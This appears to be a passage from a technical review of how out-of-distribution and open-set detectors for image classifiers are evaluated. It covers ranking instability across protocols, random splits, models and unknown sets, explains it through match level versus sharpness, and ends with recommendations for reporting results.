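The maximum logit ranked first on P1 and P2 but fourth on P3, while the top softmax probability rose from last on P1 to second on P3. All five scores are within three points of each other on P3, so that result is closer to a tie than to a new ranking. It is still enough to refute the claim that the maximum logit is better in general, because its ten-point lead over softmax on P1 disappeared on P3.

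The ranking of the training methods was much more stable. At the same 10% rate, the entropic loss came first in 13 of the 15 combinations of score and protocol. Its average lead over training on known classes alone was about six points on P1, but two on P2 and three on P3.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of similarity, because the known classes also change from one protocol to the next. A cleaner test keeps the same network and known pictures and changes only the unknowns. With the entropic loss on P1 and a threshold that accepts 1% of unknowns, the maximum logit beat OpenMax by 66% to 63% when the unknowns were new pictures of the auxiliary animals. When the unknowns were the foods, vehicles and devices, OpenMax won by 59% to 50%. Tuning doesn't explain the reversal, because Bisgin and colleagues had chosen OpenMax's settings with pictures of the auxiliary animals, which should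 have helped it on those animals. But when the threshold accepted 10% of unknowns, the two methods scored almost the same on both groups.

The choice of which training round to evaluate can also change the winner. Palechor compared networks after all 120 rounds with networks from the round that did best on a validation measure. At the 1% rate on P1, the entropic loss beat training on known classes alone by 41% to 33% after the last round. When each network was taken from its best round, the one trained on known classes alone led by 54.3% to 53.5%, with its best round being the 20th. The validation measure uses auxiliary unknowns, so the second comparison follows a calibrated protocol for both networks, even though one trained only on known classes.

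### Random splits and chance winners

Many open-set papers choose the unknown classes at random and average over five splits. In *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022) measured how much the winner of such a test depends on chance. They compared five methods: the top softmax probability, the same score with temperature scaling, ODIN, OpenMax, and Monte Carlo dropout, which averages a network's predictions over repeated runs with randomly chosen units switched off.

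One study ran 1,000 random splits on each of several colour image datasets, which took about 113 hours on two powerful graphics processors. It then drew five results for each method, recorded which method had the highest average, and repeated this 10,000 times. The share of draws that a method wins estimates its chance of coming first in a published test that uses five splits.

ODIN usually had the highest chance of coming first, but temperature scaling and OpenMax also had a substantial chance on every dataset and with every measure. Three research groups could therefore each have honestly reported a different winner. The most extreme case was Tiny ImageNet, where each of the five methods had more than a 15% chance of coming first by AUPR with unknowns as the positive class, compared with 20% if the winner were picked at random.

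The AUROC can vary with the random seed used in training as well as with the class split. When Kirchheim and colleagues repeated the training with 100 random seeds on one fixed split of the handwritten digits, the AUROC still varied a lot.

They also added splits one at a time until a statistical test found a significant difference between two methods. Five or fewer splits were enough in only six cases, and for some pairs even 1,000 splits were not enough. The true count may be lower than six, because repeating the test after each new split makes a false positive more likely.

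However, the study probably overstates the problem in one respect, because it appears to draw each method's five splits separately, while many papers run all methods on the same splits. Suppose method A beats method B by one point on every split, but AUROCs range from 70% on hard splits to 90% on easy ones. A always wins if both methods run on the same splits, but B can win if the splits are drawn separately and B's happen to be easier.

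### Seven detectors and 17 known datasets

In July 2026, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues published *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, a larger test of whether rankings carry over. They studied zero-shot detectors, which need no training on the known classes. These detectors use a vision-language model, such as CLIP, that turns pictures and text into vectors in the same space. The developer supplies the names of the known classes, and the detector checks how well a picture matches them.

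The audit covers seven detectors. Four use only the picture's similarity to each class name: the top softmax probability, the maximum logit, energy, and MCM (a softmax score with a much higher temperature). GL-MCM adds a similar score for separate patches of the picture. The Mahalanobis detector also needs unlabelled pictures of the known classes, and NegLabel adds a long list of class names from outside the known set.

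With CLIP as the model, De la Jara and colleagues tested all seven on 17 known datasets, including ImageNet, birds, food, pets, satellite pictures, sketches and handwritten digits. They leave one dataset, Textures, out of the summary because its pictures also appear among the unknowns. These are FPR95 figures for the other 16:

| Detector | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 64% | 23% (food) | 98% (satellite pictures) |
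| Maximum logit | 51% | 0% (pets) | 100% (infographics) |
| Energy | 68% | 16% (quick drawings) | 100% (clip art, infographics) |
| MCM | 56% | 8% (pets) | 98% (satellite pictures) |
| GL-MCM | 52% | 6% (food) | 96% (quick drawings) |
| Mahalanobis distance | 35% | 0% (pets, digits and others) | 96% (ImageNet) |
| NegLabel | 37% | 0% (pets) | 89% (CIFAR-100) |

Each of the seven detectors accepted more than 80% of the unknowns on at least one dataset, but they failed on different datasets. NegLabel was the best on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-100, while the Mahalanobis distance was the best on CIFAR-100 and nearly the worst on ImageNet.

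They then compared CLIP with two other models, SigLIP2 and PE-Core, using the five detectors that need only class names. They sorted the datasets into 13 groups and found that the best detector depended on the model in seven of them. With textures as the known classes, for example, GL-MCM had an FPR95 of 54% on SigLIP2 and the maximum logit had 72%. On PE-Core, GL-MCM had 55% and the maximum logit had 35%. When they resampled the test pictures, the same detector came first more than 95% of the time in 33 of the 39 combinations of dataset group and model, so most of these reversals aren't ties. However, resampling pictures doesn't account for chance in the choice of classes.

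The audit provides less evidence about unknown classes than its size suggests, because most of the known datasets were tested against the same pool of unknowns, the one that OpenOOD uses for ImageNet. This means that mainly the known classes varied. De la Jara and colleagues also didn't remove pictures of known classes from the pool, so with food as the known set, a picture of a pizza would count as unknown. They describe these tests as stress tests rather than strict tests of new classes.

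Their ImageNet results do isolate the choice of unknowns, because the known images stay the same. The table gives the FPR95 of the MCM detector with each of the three models.

| Unknown pictures | CLIP | SigLIP2 | PE-Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 88.7% | 79.2% | 85.3% |
| NINCO (near) | 79.9% | 65.8% | 71.0% |
| iNaturalist (far) | 31.9% | 30.5% | 28.0% |
| Textures (far) | 59.5% | 54.1% | 42.7% |
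| OpenImage-O (far) | 43.7% | 30.8% | 28.5% |

CLIP is last in every row, so the choice of unknowns doesn't affect the conclusion that the other two models are better. But SigLIP2 beats PE-Core on both near sets and loses to it on all three far sets, so an evaluator could make either model win by testing on only one group.

### Match level and sharpness

De la Jara and colleagues explain the reversals between detectors by two properties of the similarities. Let $\ell_c$ be the similarity between a picture and the name of class $c$. The match level is the highest similarity, and the sharpness is how far that value stands above the average:

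$$\text{level} = \max_c \ell_c, \qquad \text{sharpness} = \max_c \ell_c - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\ell_c$$

An invented example with three class names shows why a detector needs both.

| Picture | Similarities | Level | Sharpness | MCM | Energy, sign flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.32, 0.28, 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 34.3% | 1.389 |
| Unknown, weak match | 0.22, 0.18, 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 34.3% | 1.289 |
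| Unknown, vague match | 0.32, 0.31, 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 33.7% | 1.409 |

MCM gives the weak match the same score as the known picture, because a softmax ignores the overall level. At a high temperature $T$, MCM is approximately

$$\frac{1}{K} + \frac{\text{sharpness}}{KT}$$

and therefore ranks pictures almost entirely by sharpness. Energy makes the opposite mistake. It mostly follows the average similarity, so it catches the weak match but rates the vague match as more familiar than the known picture. The maximum logit uses only the level and can't separate the vague match from the known picture at all.

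Whether the level or the sharpness of the match scores better separates known from unknown pictures depends on the known classes. With birds, known and unknown pictures differ in level, and FPR95 (the share of unknowns accepted when 95% of knowns are accepted) was 2% for the maximum logit and 23% for MCM. ImageNet pictures usually match one of the 1,000 class names much better than the rest, which favours sharpness, and MCM did better there, with an FPR95 of 61% compared with 75% for the maximum logit. Satellite pictures don't match any class name sharply even when their class is known, so MCM accepted 98% of the unknowns, while energy accepted 22%.

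The number of known classes also affects which method wins. When De la Jara and colleagues tested random subsets of ImageNet's classes against a fixed set of unknowns, the maximum logit fell further behind MCM as the number of class names grew. Each added name gives an unknown image another chance of a close match. A developer who adds classes may therefore need a different detector, even if the unknowns stay the same.

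One test of this explanation ranked each picture's original score, level and sharpness against those of known pictures and kept the lowest of the three ranks. If MCM fails because it loses the level, adding the level should help it most. On five tasks with CLIP, MCM had an average FPR95 of 42.6%. Adding sharpness lowered it to 37.5%, adding the level to 32.0%, and adding both to 30.5%. Adding random noise raised it to 54.1%, so the gain didn't come from just having more ways to reject a picture.

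This evidence supports the explanation well, but supports the combined detector as a remedy less strongly. The detector was developed on smaller versions of the same five tasks, and with the other two models it made MCM worse in five of ten cases.

### The list of outside class names

NegLabel's reversal has a different cause. NegLabel selects about 10,000 names from WordNet that are unlike the known class names, and compares how well a picture matches each group. A picture that matches an outside name better than any known name is probably unknown. Compared with MCM, NegLabel lowered FPR95 by 13.1 points on ImageNet, but raised it by 6.8 points on CIFAR-100 and by 38.4 points on handwritten digits.

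The selection step barely fits the list to the known classes, though that is its purpose. The lists for the other known datasets shared between 89.5% and 93.0% of their names with the list for ImageNet. The classes in both ImageNet and SSB-hard come from WordNet, so an unknown picture in an ImageNet test often shows something named in WordNet.

Handwritten digits are a much worse fit because CLIP labels only 38% of them correctly. A handwritten 7 often matches another digit's name better than its own. It may well match one of the 10,000 added names even better, and the detector then rejects a known digit. To keep accepting 95% of the digits, the developer has to lower the threshold, which lets in more unknowns.

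The names provide auxiliary information about unknown classes without including any pictures of them. Like auxiliary pictures, they help when they resemble the test unknowns and can do harm when they don't.

### Natural or controlled unknowns

Researchers who prefer natural unknowns that resemble the known classes argue that a deployed system will encounter them. Bisgin and colleagues write that random noise "clearly does not provide any insight" into how methods react to unknown classes. Palechor raises a similar concern about unknowns from other datasets. On this view, performing best on noise or images of house numbers isn't evidence that a method can tell a Pekinese from a Chihuahua.

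Controlled or synthetic unknowns are useful because natural ones differ from known pictures in many ways at once. If one detector wins on NINCO, nobody can tell whether species, background or camera made the difference, so nobody can predict what will happen on the next set. If a generator only rotates or recolours pictures, like those of Yoon and colleagues, a failure can be traced to one cause. Synthetic unknowns can also be harder to detect than natural ones. Kirchheim and colleagues trained networks on some CIFAR-100 classes and found that the top softmax probability tended to do worse on random noise than on the withheld classes, a weakness that a test with only natural unknowns would have missed.

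The case for using natural unknown classes is stronger when deciding which of two methods to deploy, provided that the classes resemble the unknowns expected in use and their images contain no known objects. Known objects in these images can be enough to reverse the ranking of two methods. A set like Fi-ImageNet-1k, whose images also confuse people, may rank detectors differently than typical inputs would. OpenOOD's near sets for ImageNet, which are labelled by difficulty, have a related problem.

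Controlled unknowns are more useful for predicting whether a ranking of methods will carry over. Separating level from sharpness lets a developer use known pictures alone to check whether the known classes match their names sharply. If they don't, as with satellite pictures, MCM is a poor choice regardless of its ImageNet score. The bird, car and aircraft sets of Vaze and colleagues are a reasonable compromise, since they use real photographs and vary the similarity between known and unknown classes on a single scale.

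### What to report with a ranking

A paper that ranks methods should give a separate result for each set of unknowns. Averaged over the five sets in the ImageNet table above, FPR95 is 52.1% for SigLIP2 and 51.1% for PE-Core. A reader who saw only these averages would choose PE-Core without knowing that it accepts five or six percentage points more of the near unknowns than SigLIP2 does, and 11 points fewer of the textures. De la Jara and colleagues also recommend reporting the worst result and repeating the comparison whenever the known classes or the model change.

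A paper comparing methods should use the same class splits for each and report the difference between the methods on every split. Suppose method A's AUROC minus method B's is 2, −1, 3, 0 and 1 points on five splits. A leads by one point on average, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 3, so the five splits don't establish that A is better. Training with several random seeds on each split would show how much of the variation comes from the choice of classes and how much from training.

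The paper should also report the closed-set accuracy of every network, because the better detector may only be a better classifier. It should list every use of unknown samples or outside class names before the test, including in deciding when to stop training, since that choice alone was enough to change the leader on P1. If the ranking is meant to guide an operator, the paper should include a result at the threshold the operator would use, because OpenMax's nine-point lead over the maximum logit at a 1% rate disappeared at 10%.
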